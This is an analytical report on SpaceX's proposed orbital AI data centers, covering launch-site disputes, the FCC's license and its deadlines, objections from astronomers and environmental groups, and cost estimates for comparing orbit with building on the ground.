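
The best-known dispute is at Starbase. When SpaceX first launched the full Starship, in April 2023, the engines tore up the concrete under the pad. The US Fish and Wildlife Service found debris across about 385 acres and a 3.5-acre fire in Boca Chica State Park. Pulverized concrete came down as far as 6.5 miles away. Environmental groups and the Carrizo/Comecrudo Nation of Texas sued the FAA within two weeks, arguing that it should have studied the effects on wildlife more thoroughly. A federal judge ruled against them in September 2025.

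SpaceX then installed a system that protects the pad by flooding it with water during launches. The EPA found that the company had discharged this water into nearby wetlands without the right permit, and SpaceX agreed in 2024 to pay about $148,000. SpaceX said regulators had told the company it could keep operating, much as xAI has said about its turbines in Southaven.

Residents have also fought over access to land. In 2021, local groups sued over Cameron County's closures of the public beach at Boca Chica for launches and some tests. In 2024 the state parks commission approved a trade that would have given SpaceX 43 acres of the state park for about 477 acres elsewhere. Opponents sued, and SpaceX dropped the deal later that year.

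In California the main complaint is about sonic booms. The California Coastal Commission objected in October 2024 to a plan for 50 SpaceX launches a year from Vandenberg, and again in August 2025 to a plan for as many as 100. The Air Force approved the increase anyway, and the state commission could not stop launches from a federal base. County boards have more power over data centers, because they can often refuse to rezone the land.

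People who live near a launch site generally have less power to block it than people who live near a proposed data center. That makes moving to orbit more useful to a company that wants to avoid a local veto, and less fair to the people near the pads. There are far fewer launch sites, though, and three or four could serve satellites that replace dozens of data centers if Starship ever flies often enough.

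### The local grievances compared

According to Notebookcheck, SpaceX sees not needing zoning permits as one of Starmind's advantages. The satellites themselves don't need them, but Starmind still needs factories and launch pads on the ground. SpaceX is building a satellite factory in Bastrop, Texas, and planning the Terafab chip plant with Tesla. Chip plants use a lot of electricity and water, but data centers on the ground need chips too, so putting data centers in orbit adds to that use only if satellites wear out or break sooner than equipment on the ground.

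Water use falls sharply. The pad's flooding system uses roughly 350,000 gallons per launch, so launching a gigawatt of capacity would take about 50 to 60 million gallons. Spread over five years, that is 10 to 13 million gallons a year, less than half of what the well owner may pump annually for the Project Blue campus in Arizona.

Orbital data centers compare worst with those on Earth when it comes to noise. Turbines and fans at a data center on the ground produce a constant hum that can keep people awake for years. A rocket launch is over in minutes but is far louder, and a returning booster adds a sonic boom. Kent Gee and colleagues at Brigham Young University measured a Starship flight in 2024 and found that it made at least as much noise as ten Falcon 9 launches. People can put up with that a few times a year, but several launches a day would be a serious problem for the nearest towns.

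Orbit compares better on air pollution than its critics tend to assume. A Starship burns a little over 1,000 tons of methane per launch, so launching a gigawatt of data centers would release roughly 400,000 to 550,000 tons of carbon dioxide. A one-gigawatt gas plant emits about 3.5 million tons every year, along with the nitrogen oxides that people in Southaven are suing over. The figure for orbit excludes emissions from making the satellites and the soot that rockets leave high in the atmosphere, where it does more harm. About 1,700 old satellites per gigawatt would also burn up on reentry each year, adding around 3,000 tons or more of vaporized material to the upper atmosphere.

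Moving data centers to orbit would also take away the property tax and construction jobs they bring to the towns and counties that host them.

The table applies only to computing that moves to orbit. All five grievances remain for the training clusters and other sites that stay on the ground.

| Grievance | Effect of moving to orbit | What remains on the ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power bills | Removes the computers' demand on the grid | Factories that make chips and satellites still need grid power |
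| Water | Removes cooling water and moves a smaller demand to launch sites | Water for flooding the pad, and the chip plants' supply |
| Noise | Moves it to launch sites | Launches and sonic booms, much louder than a data center but brief |
| Land | Removes the campus and moves some conflict to launch sites | Closed beaches, disturbed wildlife habitat, factories and small ground stations |
| Air pollution | Removes turbine exhaust and moves some pollution to launch sites and the upper atmosphere | Rocket exhaust near the pads, and emissions from factories |

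## Who must approve data centers in orbit and who objects

Two federal agencies make most of the decisions about a data center in orbit. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the satellites' radios and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the rockets. No town or county votes on either license. On November 25, 2026, the FCC authorized SpaceX to deploy up to one million Starmind satellites. It put off deciding how SpaceX may dispose of those in higher orbits, and it said that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

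### Which agencies decide

The FCC assigns frequencies so that users don't interfere with each other. Smith (2026) explains in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the agency also sets deadlines for launching satellites, because a company that holds frequencies without using them keeps others out. The FCC had authority over Starmind's million satellites because of their backup radios. The satellites would send their data by laser to Starlink, and operators would need the radio link only to check on a satellite and steer it if the lasers failed.

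No other US agency licenses the general operation of a commercial satellite. The Commerce Department licenses satellites that take pictures of Earth, but computing in orbit needs no such license.

The FAA reviews each launch operation for public safety, insurance and effects on the environment around the pad. It also reviews what a rocket carries, except for anything the FCC already regulates. KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing* reports that the FAA has approved Starship launches from one of the two Florida pads SpaceX wants to use.

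The public can take part only in writing. SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026, and the FCC opened the application for comment on February 4, with a deadline of March 6, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX had told the agency that the system was a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the full power of its star. The company replied to its critics on March 16 in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), saying it wanted the satellites to meet surging demand for AI computing.

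The decision took just under ten months, about as long as a slow rezoning of a single site. At AI1's average load, a million satellites would have as much capacity as 150 campuses the size of the one proposed in Janesville, Wisconsin, and each campus would need its own local approvals.

### What the FCC granted

The FCC labeled its order "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). SpaceX may use six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, each with a set inclination (the tilt of the orbit relative to the equator).

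According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, the radio license lets SpaceX use 18.8–19.3 gigahertz for signals to the ground and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz for signals to the satellites, but only for backup and emergencies. SpaceX must accept interference from other operators and stop transmitting at once if it causes harmful interference itself. These terms would severely limit an internet service, but a data center that sends its results by laser can operate under them.

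The license lasts 15 years, starting when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in 2027, as Musk hopes, the license would expire in 2042, two years after the deadline for completing the constellation.

### The deadlines in gigawatts

SpaceX has to meet four deadlines to keep the license. A satellite counts towards them only if it is operating in its assigned orbit, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The table converts the deadlines into computing capacity at AI1's average of 120 kilowatts.

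| Deadline | Satellites | Capacity | Average pace since the previous deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 120 kilowatts | – |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW | 6 GW a year |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW | 16 GW a year |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW | 30 GW a year |

The first deadline is very easy to meet, since it falls about six years after Musk hopes to start launching. The spacing of the deadlines matches the schedule that the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, sets for large constellations. The FCC's older, stricter rule required half of a constellation to be deployed within six years.

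The later deadlines are much harder to meet, and the FAA may be the tighter constraint. A hundred thousand AI1 satellites would weigh 170,000 to 210,000 tons, or 1,700 to 2,100 Starship loads. At the 145 launches a year that federal agencies have approved or studied for Starbase and Florida, launching them would take 12 to 14 years, but SpaceX has nine. It will need either lighter satellites or permission for many more launches.

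The complete constellation would total 120 GW, less than the 200 GW a year that Musk described to Baron. But the license limits the number of satellites, not their power, and SpaceX told the FCC that it plans several versions. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX could launch about 200,000 a year without exceeding a million. To add 200 GW a year, each satellite would need about one megawatt, roughly eight times AI1's load, and a radiator about eight times as large.

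The FCC has also shown that it will relax deadlines. Amazon had to have 1,616 satellites for its Leo internet service in orbit by July 30, 2026. The agency waived that deadline in June but took away Amazon's spectrum priority until March 2028, according to *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX had opposed the extension. The same penalty would hardly affect Starmind, which already has no protection from interference.

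### Satellites above 600 kilometers

The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two bands that lie entirely below 600 kilometers. The other four start at 686 kilometers or higher, and SpaceX must apply to modify its license and submit a final plan before using them.

The higher a dead satellite orbits, the longer it stays up, because there is less air to slow it. At 550 kilometers, drag brings it down within several years. At 700 kilometers that usually takes decades, and at 1,000 kilometers many centuries. A dead AI1 would fall sooner than a compact satellite because its huge panels catch more air, but they would also make it a bigger target for collisions on the way down.

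The FCC normally requires operators in these orbits to bring a satellite back into the atmosphere within five years of the end of its mission. SpaceX asked for a waiver to move some of its higher satellites into disposal orbits around Earth or into orbit around the Sun. Rabie (2026), in *Feds Approve SpaceX’s AI Data Center Satellites*, reports that the agency found too little information about how this would work. It deferred the request rather than refusing it, so SpaceX can try again with more detail.

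The agency had done much the same in January, when it approved more Starlink satellites but deferred 14,988 meant for orbits above 600 kilometers (SatNews, 2026). The deferral probably won't delay Starmind's start, because AI1's planned altitude is about 600 kilometers and SpaceX can begin in the lower bands. It would matter later if those bands became too crowded to hold most of a million satellites.

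### The night sky

The American Astronomical Society, the main professional body for astronomers in the United States, said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision. It had warned that larger spacecraft in higher orbits would stay bright longer, because a high satellite remains in sunlight well after sunset on the ground.

If a million satellites were spread evenly around the planet at altitudes of 600 to 1,000 kilometers, 40,000 to 70,000 would be above any observer's horizon at any moment. By comparison, a person at a dark site can see only a few thousand stars.

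Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits follow the line between day and night, so an observatory near the equator would have them in view for up to about two hours after sunset and before sunrise, and hardly at all around midnight. Much of astronomy would therefore suffer less than one would expect from the number of satellites. Asteroid searches would suffer more, because astronomers have to use twilight to look for objects that approach from the Sun's direction. Observatories far from the equator would have the satellites in view for longer in summer.

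The society raised heat as a separate problem. A radiator at 57°C glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers, which passes through the atmosphere and which infrared telescopes on the ground observe. Painting a satellite black would reduce the sunlight it reflects, but SpaceX cannot reduce the radiator's infrared glow without stopping it from cooling the chips.

### Collisions and burning satellites

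Rabie estimates that Starmind would multiply the number of satellites in orbit by about 50. The number of pairs that could collide would grow by the square of that, or about 2,500 times. SpaceX can keep its own working satellites apart by flying them in orderly lanes, so the risk of collision would rise much less. The bigger worry is satellites that stop responding. If 1% of the constellation did, that would be 10,000 satellites, nearly as many as Starlink has working today.

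The choice of orbit adds to the danger. Smith points out that satellites can travel along the day-night line in either direction, crossing the equator northward at dawn or at dusk. Two satellites traveling in opposite directions would meet almost head-on, at about 15 kilometers a second. Operators can avoid this by agreeing on separate altitudes, but that requires cooperation among competitors from different countries. The Secure World Foundation, which promotes the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies planning orbital data centers, five of them American.

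*FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones. Canada's three Radarsat Constellation satellites, which monitor sea ice and shipping by radar, use a dawn-dusk orbit at about 593 kilometers. Canada has no vote at the FCC, which cleared the Starmind satellites.

In its *SWF Filing*, Secure World Foundation credited American companies' innovation before listing its concerns. It did not treat orbital computing as illegitimate, but it wanted a "robust technical review" that would cover the extra launches and the pollution from reentry as well as radio interference.

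Reentry may be the most serious of these objections, because the effects would be global and scientists understand them poorly. If AI1 satellites last five years, a full constellation would send about 200,000 of them into the atmosphere every year, or 340,000 to 420,000 tons of material. Meteors bring in very roughly 15,000 tons a year, with far less aluminum. Burning aluminum forms oxide particles that may damage the ozone layer. Nobody has observed the effects of reentries on anything like this scale.

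The two concerns also conflict. The FCC's usual rule limits debris by making operators burn up their satellites. SpaceX has asked for a waiver to send some of its satellites elsewhere, which would reduce the harm to the atmosphere. That favors granting the waiver, if SpaceX can show that the disposal method works.

### The objections from rivals

Amazon Leo and the satellite internet company Viasat also objected, and CircleID lists interference and crowded orbits among critics' concerns. Amazon and Viasat have commercial reasons to slow SpaceX down, but dealing with interference is central to the FCC's job. Critics got much of what they could reasonably want on interference, because SpaceX must coordinate with other operators and give way to them.

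American rivals may not oppose the idea of orbital data centers for long. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026), the FCC chairman listed plans for 88,000 orbital data centers from Starcloud and 51,000 from Blue Origin, the space company founded by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Any precedent that made Starmind's license harder to get would also apply to these companies.

### The FCC's answer on the environment

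Smith reports that the FCC ruled that any effects on the environment or astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The FCC also declined to carry out the comprehensive environmental assessment that several groups had requested.

There is a reasonable legal argument for this. Congress created the FCC to regulate communications, and the law that governs it doesn't mention telescopes or the upper atmosphere. But the FCC has taken a broader view of its powers before. The law doesn't mention space debris either, yet the agency regulates it as part of its duty to protect the public interest. In 2022 it required SpaceX to work with the National Science Foundation to limit Starlink's effects on optical astronomy.

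The astronomers reply that the FCC should consider these effects "in the absence of another licensing agency that can take these concerns into account." They are right that there is no such agency. The FAA looks mainly at the launch and its surroundings and leaves the satellites' radios to the FCC, so no agency has to weigh the combined effect of a million satellites before they launch.

The gap is partly deliberate. The FCC exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules on September 30, 2026, two months before the Starmind order (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*). The FAA has proposed waiving environmental rules at launch sites.

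### The chances of an appeal

The FCC's Space Bureau issued the order on behalf of the commissioners. Opponents have 30 days, until late December 2026, to ask the bureau to reconsider the order or the commissioners to review it. They generally have to ask the commissioners for review before they can go to court, and the license stays in force in the meantime.

Earlier cases suggest that a court challenge would be difficult. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Viasat's environmental case against a Starlink license. It found the risk to Viasat's satellite too speculative and held that environmental law does not protect a company from losing business to a competitor. In 2024 the same court upheld another Starlink license against the International Dark-Sky Association, which had wanted an environmental review. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies more leeway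 over environmental reviews.

Scale would give a new challenge one stronger argument. The 2024 case concerned about 7,500 satellites, and a judge might find it harder to accept that a million need no assessment. Still, an appeal seems more likely to win a delay or a better explanation from the FCC than to stop Starmind.

### Whether opposition follows computing into orbit

Data centers in orbit have already drawn some opposition. Bill Stewart, a New York resident, started a petition against SpaceX's satellite application and filed a formal challenge at the FCC. In *Major Legal Breakthrough & The "Smoking Gun" in Our Fight* (2026), he said his side had dismantled SpaceX's main legal argument by showing that Starcloud had a similar plan. The FCC approved the satellites anyway. In late September, six months after the comment period closed, an environmental group was still contesting SpaceX's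 arguments in CSE's *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication re* (2026).

The opponents of data centers in orbit so far are mostly professionals with a specific interest, such as astronomers, along with environmental groups and competing companies. Data centers on the ground are stopped by a different kind of opposition. The people of Southaven, for example, live with the noise of particular turbines and can name the officials who allowed them. The harm from satellites is spread so widely that each person is affected only slightly, which makes it hard to organize a campaign.

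Public opinion could change once people can see the satellites. Starlink drew little public attention until 2019, when its first satellites crossed the sky as trains of lights. A visible constellation owned by Musk, whom many Democrats already dislike, might quickly become unpopular. But opponents would have to act through Congress or a presidential election, because there is no local vote on satellites. People near the launch sites have a more direct grievance but not much more power to stop the project.

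### What Congress or a later administration could change

The new Democratic majorities can do little about the license before 2029. Congress could amend the law to make the FCC consider astronomy or the atmosphere, but Trump could veto the bill. Committees can't cancel the license, but they could hold hearings on how SpaceX won it, which might embarrass the company. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the approval "historic" less than a month after Musk had spent about half a billion dollars, mostly on helping Republicans.

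The Senate could also refuse to confirm new FCC commissioners. If the commission fell below three members, it could not vote. That would hardly hurt SpaceX, because the bureau's order would remain in effect and the staff could keep processing routine applications.

It is also not clear that Democrats at the FCC want to slow satellite licensing. In July 2026 the commission adopted new licensing rules with "bright-line criteria" for deciding when an application serves the public interest, according to the FCC (2026). Anna Gomez, the Democratic commissioner, voted for them along with the two Republicans.

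A president elected in 2028 would have more options. Revoking the license would be hard, since the FCC has to show cause and hold a hearing. It would be much easier to withhold things SpaceX still needs. A new FCC majority could reject the debris plan for the four higher bands, limit how bright later satellites may be, or refuse to extend a deadline. The FAA could be slow to allow more launches, and its launch licenses last at most five years, so SpaceX will have to keep applying for new ones. There will be two presidential elections before the 100,000-satellite deadline in 2035.

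Moving to orbit therefore replaces many small political risks with one large one. If Texas pauses data centers, SpaceX can keep building in Mississippi, but if the FCC refuses to approve them in orbit, SpaceX has no equivalent agency to apply to. This looks attractive while Trump is president and the federal government is promoting the project. Under a hostile administration, it could be worse than opposition from a few counties, although the Pentagon and NASA depend so heavily on SpaceX's rockets that any president would have reason to hold back.

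## How much local delay would make orbit worth its cost

A company that loses a ground site mostly loses time, since it can usually build somewhere else. Moving to orbit to avoid local opposition makes sense only if the delay would cost more than the satellites. At 2026 prices, it almost never would. That could change in the early 2030s if satellites and launches become as cheap as optimists expect.

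### Musk's forecast and Google's factor of 100

On October 31, 2026, four days before his election-night post, Musk wrote on X that the orbital compute SpaceX deploys each month would probably overtake ground compute around the end of 2028, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* He expected orbit to be far ahead in 2029.

Musk was replying to a financial model by Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, which owns a lot of SpaceX stock. Maguire projects that SpaceX's ground capacity will grow from 1 GW at the start of 2026 to 21 GW at the end of 2028, according to the Chinese financial report *太空AI时代”很快到来？* (东方财富网, 2026). Musk thought the model might be too conservative.

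The forecast is about new capacity per month, although the Chinese report's opening lines describe it as being about all the capacity in place. Given what Musk was replying to, he probably meant SpaceX's own additions, not the world's. Even on that reading, if SpaceX were still adding 10 GW a year on the ground, it would have to put more than 0.8 GW into orbit every month. That is about 7,000 AI1 satellites a month, or four or five Starship launches a day, roughly a year after the first satellite is due to launch. The forecast is very unlikely to come true by the end of 2028 unless SpaceX's construction on the ground collapses.

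In remarks reported about a week later, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, said an orbital data center could be up to 100 times as expensive as one on the ground, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. She was speaking at a conference the technology news site held in Napa Valley. Her view is very different from Musk's, but the coverage doesn't show that she was responding to his forecast.

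Corio's factor compares the cost of data centers in orbit with the cost of data centers on the ground, rather than launch prices or electricity bills. Neither account says whether she included the chips, or whether she meant construction costs or lifetime costs.

The short seller Jim Chanos took Corio to mean $5 trillion per gigawatt, 100 times the ground cost of about $50 billion with chips included. That is hard to believe for a large fleet. Chips make up about 70% of the ground cost and cost nearly the same in orbit, so everything else would have to cost more than 300 times as much. But a prototype could easily cost 100 times as much per gigawatt. A one-kilowatt satellite like Google's would if it cost $5 million to build and launch. Corio may have been thinking of hardware on that scale, and in any case she said "up to", which makes her figure a ceiling.

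Travis Beals, who leads Google's Project Suncatcher, doesn't expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on the ground within five years. Google has no obvious reason to understate the prospects of computing in orbit, since its parent company, Alphabet, held 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025 and Suncatcher needs cheap launches to succeed.

### Independent estimates

Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) published the most detailed public estimate in *To Boldly Go*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. They priced a small cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs, drawing 30.5 kilowatts and deployed in 2026.

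| Item | Orbit | Ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, servers and networking | $0.98 million | $0.99 million |
| Launch | $1.6 million | – |
| Satellite, or building and power equipment | about $1.5 million | $0.38 million |
| Total up-front cost | $4.1 million | $1.4 million |
| Cost per GPU-hour | $8.64 | $2.37 |
| Cost per GPU-hour, allowing for failures | $10.91 | $2.49 |

The claim that orbit costs three times as much almost certainly comes from these figures, since $4.1 million divided by $1.4 million is 2.9. It appears in the title of 钛媒体's *贵3倍也要上天，国际巨头押注太空算力到底在赌什么？*, a Chinese article that credits SemiAnalysis and that its publisher labels AI-generated.

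By the same estimate, orbit is 3.6 times as expensive per GPU-hour, or 4.4 times after allowing for failures. Semafor's *The case for space data centers* (2026) rounded this to "roughly four times". Excluding the chips, orbit is about eight times as expensive. The hourly gap is wider than the up-front gap mainly because a satellite lasts about five years and a building about 15. SemiAnalysis also assumes that investors will want a higher return on something so new, and that operators will need 20% more GPUs as spares.

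A separate, lower estimate comes from Brendan Burke, an analyst at the Futurum Group. Before the cost of chips, he put orbit at about $75 per watt and the ground at $17, a ratio of about 4.5, according to Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026). Adding chips at SemiAnalysis's price of roughly $32 per watt lowers the ratio to 2.2. Leaving out the chips always makes orbit look worse by comparison, so the headline ratios differ more than the analysts' underlying estimates.

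Ground costs vary too. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), an engineering paper, gives a range of $10 to $40 per watt for a ground facility without chips. SemiAnalysis's figure works out to about $12.50, near the bottom of that range, so a more expensive ground site would narrow the cost gap with orbit.

SemiAnalysis may also be too pessimistic about weight. Its launch cost implies that a 30.5-kilowatt satellite weighs roughly one ton, about twice the weight per kilowatt that SpaceX has published for AI1. If SpaceX can build AI1 that light, it would pay about half as much for launch per kilowatt.

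Nishball and colleagues expect orbital data centers to cost about 30% more than ones on the ground by the early 2030s and to reach the same cost around 2040. In what they call the "Elon Musk" scenario, construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades, and orbit nearly matches the ground on cost by the early 2030s. They describe both cases as optimistic. The consulting firm Bain also thinks orbital data centers could begin to scale in the early 2030s.

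Semafor says public backlash could make orbit a necessity. SemiAnalysis refers to "regulatory and capacity bottlenecks", which also covers shortages of turbines and grid equipment. Musk posted a similar prediction in August, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Hit Earth's Power Wall in 2029* (2026). He wrote that orbit would probably be the only way to scale AI from sometime in 2029, because of limited power and permitting problems on land.

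### What launches cost

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Project Suncatcher, suggests that launch would need to cost about $200 per kilogram. At that price, launching a satellite like those in Starlink's second generation would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life, which is within the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt that US data centers pay for electricity each year. So $200 is roughly the price at which launch costs no more than the electricity it replaces. This comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite and its chips, and the paper doesn't include a full economic analysis.

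Current prices are much higher. SpaceX charges $350,000 to carry up to 50 kilograms on a shared flight to a sun-synchronous orbit and $7,000 for each extra kilogram, according to New Space Economy. SemiAnalysis estimates that a customer who fills a whole Falcon 9 pays about $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram.

The first known price for a Starship launch is $90 million. *Voyager's 10-K Accidentally Disclosed the Most Important Number in Space Economics* (Okafor, 2026) takes this figure from an annual report by the space company Voyager Technologies. That comes to $600 per kilogram if the rocket carries 150 tons, or $900 if it carries 100.

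The table applies these prices to a gigawatt of AI1 satellites, which would weigh 14,000 to 18,000 tons.

| Launch option | Price per kilogram | Cost to launch one gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared Falcon 9 | $7,000 | $98–126 billion |
| Whole Falcon 9 | $1,400–1,800 | $20–32 billion |
| Starship, at the price to Voyager and 150 tons | $600 | $8–11 billion |
| Suncatcher's threshold | $200 | about $3–4 billion |

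These prices include SpaceX's profit, but SpaceX itself would pay only its own costs. SpaceX says in its prospectus that Starship could cut the cost of reaching orbit by 99% or more, according to Contrary Research. If the baseline is NASA's historical average of about $18,500 per kilogram, the cost would fall to $185 per kilogram or less.

But cheap launches would not be enough. SemiAnalysis estimates that the satellite itself costs about $49 billion per gigawatt without chips or launch, compared with $12.5 billion for the building it replaces. Even if launches were free, orbit would cost about 1.8 times as much as the ground. Besides cutting launch costs, SpaceX would have to make radiators, solar panels and satellite bodies far more cheaply. It has a better chance than most companies because it already mass-produces Starlink satellites.

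### Starship's autumn flights

Starship reached orbit for the first time on its 14th test flight, on September 28, 2026, and released 26 Starlink satellites. SpaceX cut the mission short because an engine had shut down early during the ascent, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026).

Starship's 15th test flight began on November 13, a week after Musk's talk with Baron. The upper stage released another 26 satellites, spent most of a day in orbit and returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it for the first time (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but diverted it into the Gulf of Mexico for safety reasons. It had caught boosters on three earlier test flights (Boyle, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for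 Safety's Sake*, 2026).

SpaceX has caught both parts of the rocket, but never on the same flight. It hasn't reflown a caught upper stage, and the savings depend on doing that many times. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that using each part ten times could bring SpaceX's own cost down to about $60 per kilogram. Customers would then pay less than $250 per kilogram, even if SpaceX kept its highest estimated profit margin.

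The next Starship flight will use two new vehicles. Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*, reported on December 1 that SpaceX still expected to fly in December, though December 10 had disappeared from FAA documents as the date. This flight was supposed to be Starship's first from Florida, but the first Florida launch may now wait until February.

Launch frequency matters as much as reuse. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect prices to fall by about 20% each time SpaceX doubles the total mass it has launched. On that trend the price would reach $200 around 2035, but only with about 180 Starship launches a year. With 70% fewer launches, it would still fall to about $300. The last two flights were 46 days apart, a pace of about eight a year. Musk said in August that Starship could be launching at least once a day "probably a year from now" (Fortune,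 2026). In the industry analysis *SpaceX's Starship*, Kasaboski (2026) expects the rocket to affect launch frequency and prices less than satellite companies hope.

### The break-even delay

Suppose a company can build a gigawatt in orbit now or wait for a ground site. Orbit costs more, but waiting costs money too. The two choices cost the same when the delay is

D = (O − G) / V

O and G are the costs of a gigawatt in orbit and on the ground, V is the value the company loses for each year it waits, and D is the break-even delay in years. If the ground site will open in less than D years, the company should wait for it.

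The round numbers here illustrate the formula and are not estimates. Suppose G is $50 billion and V is $10 billion a year. If orbit costs three times as much as the ground, O is $150 billion and D is (150 − 50) / 10 = 10 years. If orbit costs only 20% more, O is $60 billion and D is one year. D depends heavily on both the premium for orbit and V.

The estimates above give values for O and G. Scaled up to a gigawatt, SemiAnalysis's small cluster would cost about $134 billion in orbit and $46 billion on the ground, a difference of $88 billion.

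V is much harder to estimate, and the sources' figures differ by a factor of ten. Nishball and colleagues estimate that getting 200 megawatts running six months early is worth $400–500 million, or $4–5 billion per gigawatt for each year of delay. They put annual revenue at $12–13 billion per gigawatt. A year's delay costs less than a year's revenue because the company still earns most of that revenue later and can also postpone much of its spending.

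SpaceX's contracts suggest much higher revenue. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs and other equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). If each GPU needs 1.9 kilowatts, as in SemiAnalysis's cluster, the contract brings in over $50 billion per gigawatt a year. Musk has claimed $30 to $50 per watt, or $30–50 billion per gigawatt, according to INDmoney, and Maguire's model uses about $40 billion. SpaceX's chief financial officer told investors that new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year, which would also require revenue of about $50 billion per gigawatt a year.

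Another contract provides a rough check. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX AI Revenue Could Overtake Starlink* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. Together the two customers pay about $26 billion a year at full rates. Even if they used all of the 1.4 GW that SpaceX had in mid-October, they would be paying almost $19 billion a year per gigawatt, well above SemiAnalysis's figure.

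The table gives D for a low, a middle and a high value of V.

| Cost estimate | Extra cost of orbit per gigawatt | V = $4.5 billion | V = $12.5 billion | V = $50 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | $88 billion | 20 years | 7 years | 1.8 years |
| Futurum, 2026 | $58 billion | 13 years | 4.6 years | 1.2 years |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026, with free launches | $36 billion | 8 years | 2.9 years | 9 months |
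| SemiAnalysis forecast for the early 2030s (30% premium) | $14 billion | 3 years | 1.1 years | 3 months |

The last row is the roughest estimate, because SemiAnalysis's 30% refers to the cost of computing over time, but the table applies it to the up-front cost.

If the local delay would have to last more than five years to make orbit worth its cost, orbit doesn't pay, because the satellites would wear out before then and the company would have to buy a second set. At SemiAnalysis's hourly cost, a gigawatt in orbit costs about $40 billion a year to own and run, so a company that earned $12.5 billion a year from it would lose money even if it could never build on the ground again.

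The answer is very different at the high value of V. Google's payments work out to about $11.50 per GPU-hour, slightly more than the $10.91 that SemiAnalysis calculates for orbit. At that price, satellites built at 2026 costs could just about pay for themselves. But Google's contract ends in June 2029, and a satellite launched in 2028 would have to keep earning that much until 2033. The price would probably fall well before then, as companies build more chips and data centers.

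The high price also reflects a shortage of chips more than a shortage of sites. SemiAnalysis finds that chip production now limits the growth of AI computing, and expects tens of gigawatts of spare data center capacity over the next few years. If so, chips meant for a blocked site can be installed in another building and earn revenue there. The site's developer may lose a great deal, but the owner of the chips, who chooses between Earth and orbit, would lose much less than $50 billion a year.

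### The wait for orbit

The simple formula assumes that a company can have a gigawatt in orbit immediately, which it can't. Let W be the number of years by which orbit would start later than the ground site would have without any opposition. The break-even delay then becomes

D = W + (O − G) / V

If W is two years, the illustrative case in which orbit costs 20% more needs a delay of three years instead of one.

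W depends mostly on Starship. An unopposed ground site typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, and Musk expects significant volume in orbit in 2028, so W could be under a year for a few satellites. A full gigawatt would need 140 to 180 launches, which would take around 20 years at the autumn's pace of about eight a year, or five or six months with daily launches.

Even at the 145 launches a year that federal agencies have approved or studied, SpaceX could add only about one gigawatt of orbital data center capacity annually. For the rest of the 2020s, orbital data centers could therefore replace only a small fraction of the projects that local opposition blocks or delays.

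### Alternatives on the ground

Orbit also has to compete with the next-best ground site, since a company that loses one site doesn't have to keep waiting for it. If the alternative costs G₂ and opens D₂ years late, orbit is the better choice only when

V × (D₂ − W) > O − G₂

Suppose the alternative costs $8 billion more per gigawatt than the blocked site and opens a year late. At SemiAnalysis's 2026 costs, the alternative is a better choice than orbit at all three values of V, even if orbit had no wait. With a 30% premium for orbit and no wait, orbit would be the better choice at the middle and high values. The case for orbit as an escape from local opposition is therefore weak now but could become reasonable in the 2030s.

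**Paying communities.** Developers could spend heavily on local goodwill and still pay far less than the premium for orbit. One percent of $88 billion is $880 million, enough to give 20,000 households near a one-gigawatt site $44,000 each. Developers usually offer far less, often as community-wide benefits instead of checks. According to TechRadar, Google prepays for grid upgrades in more than nine states, posts bonds to restore the land and no longer asks local governments to sign non-disclosure agreements. Corio blamed much of the backlash on less experienced developers, although established companies such as Oracle have faced it too.

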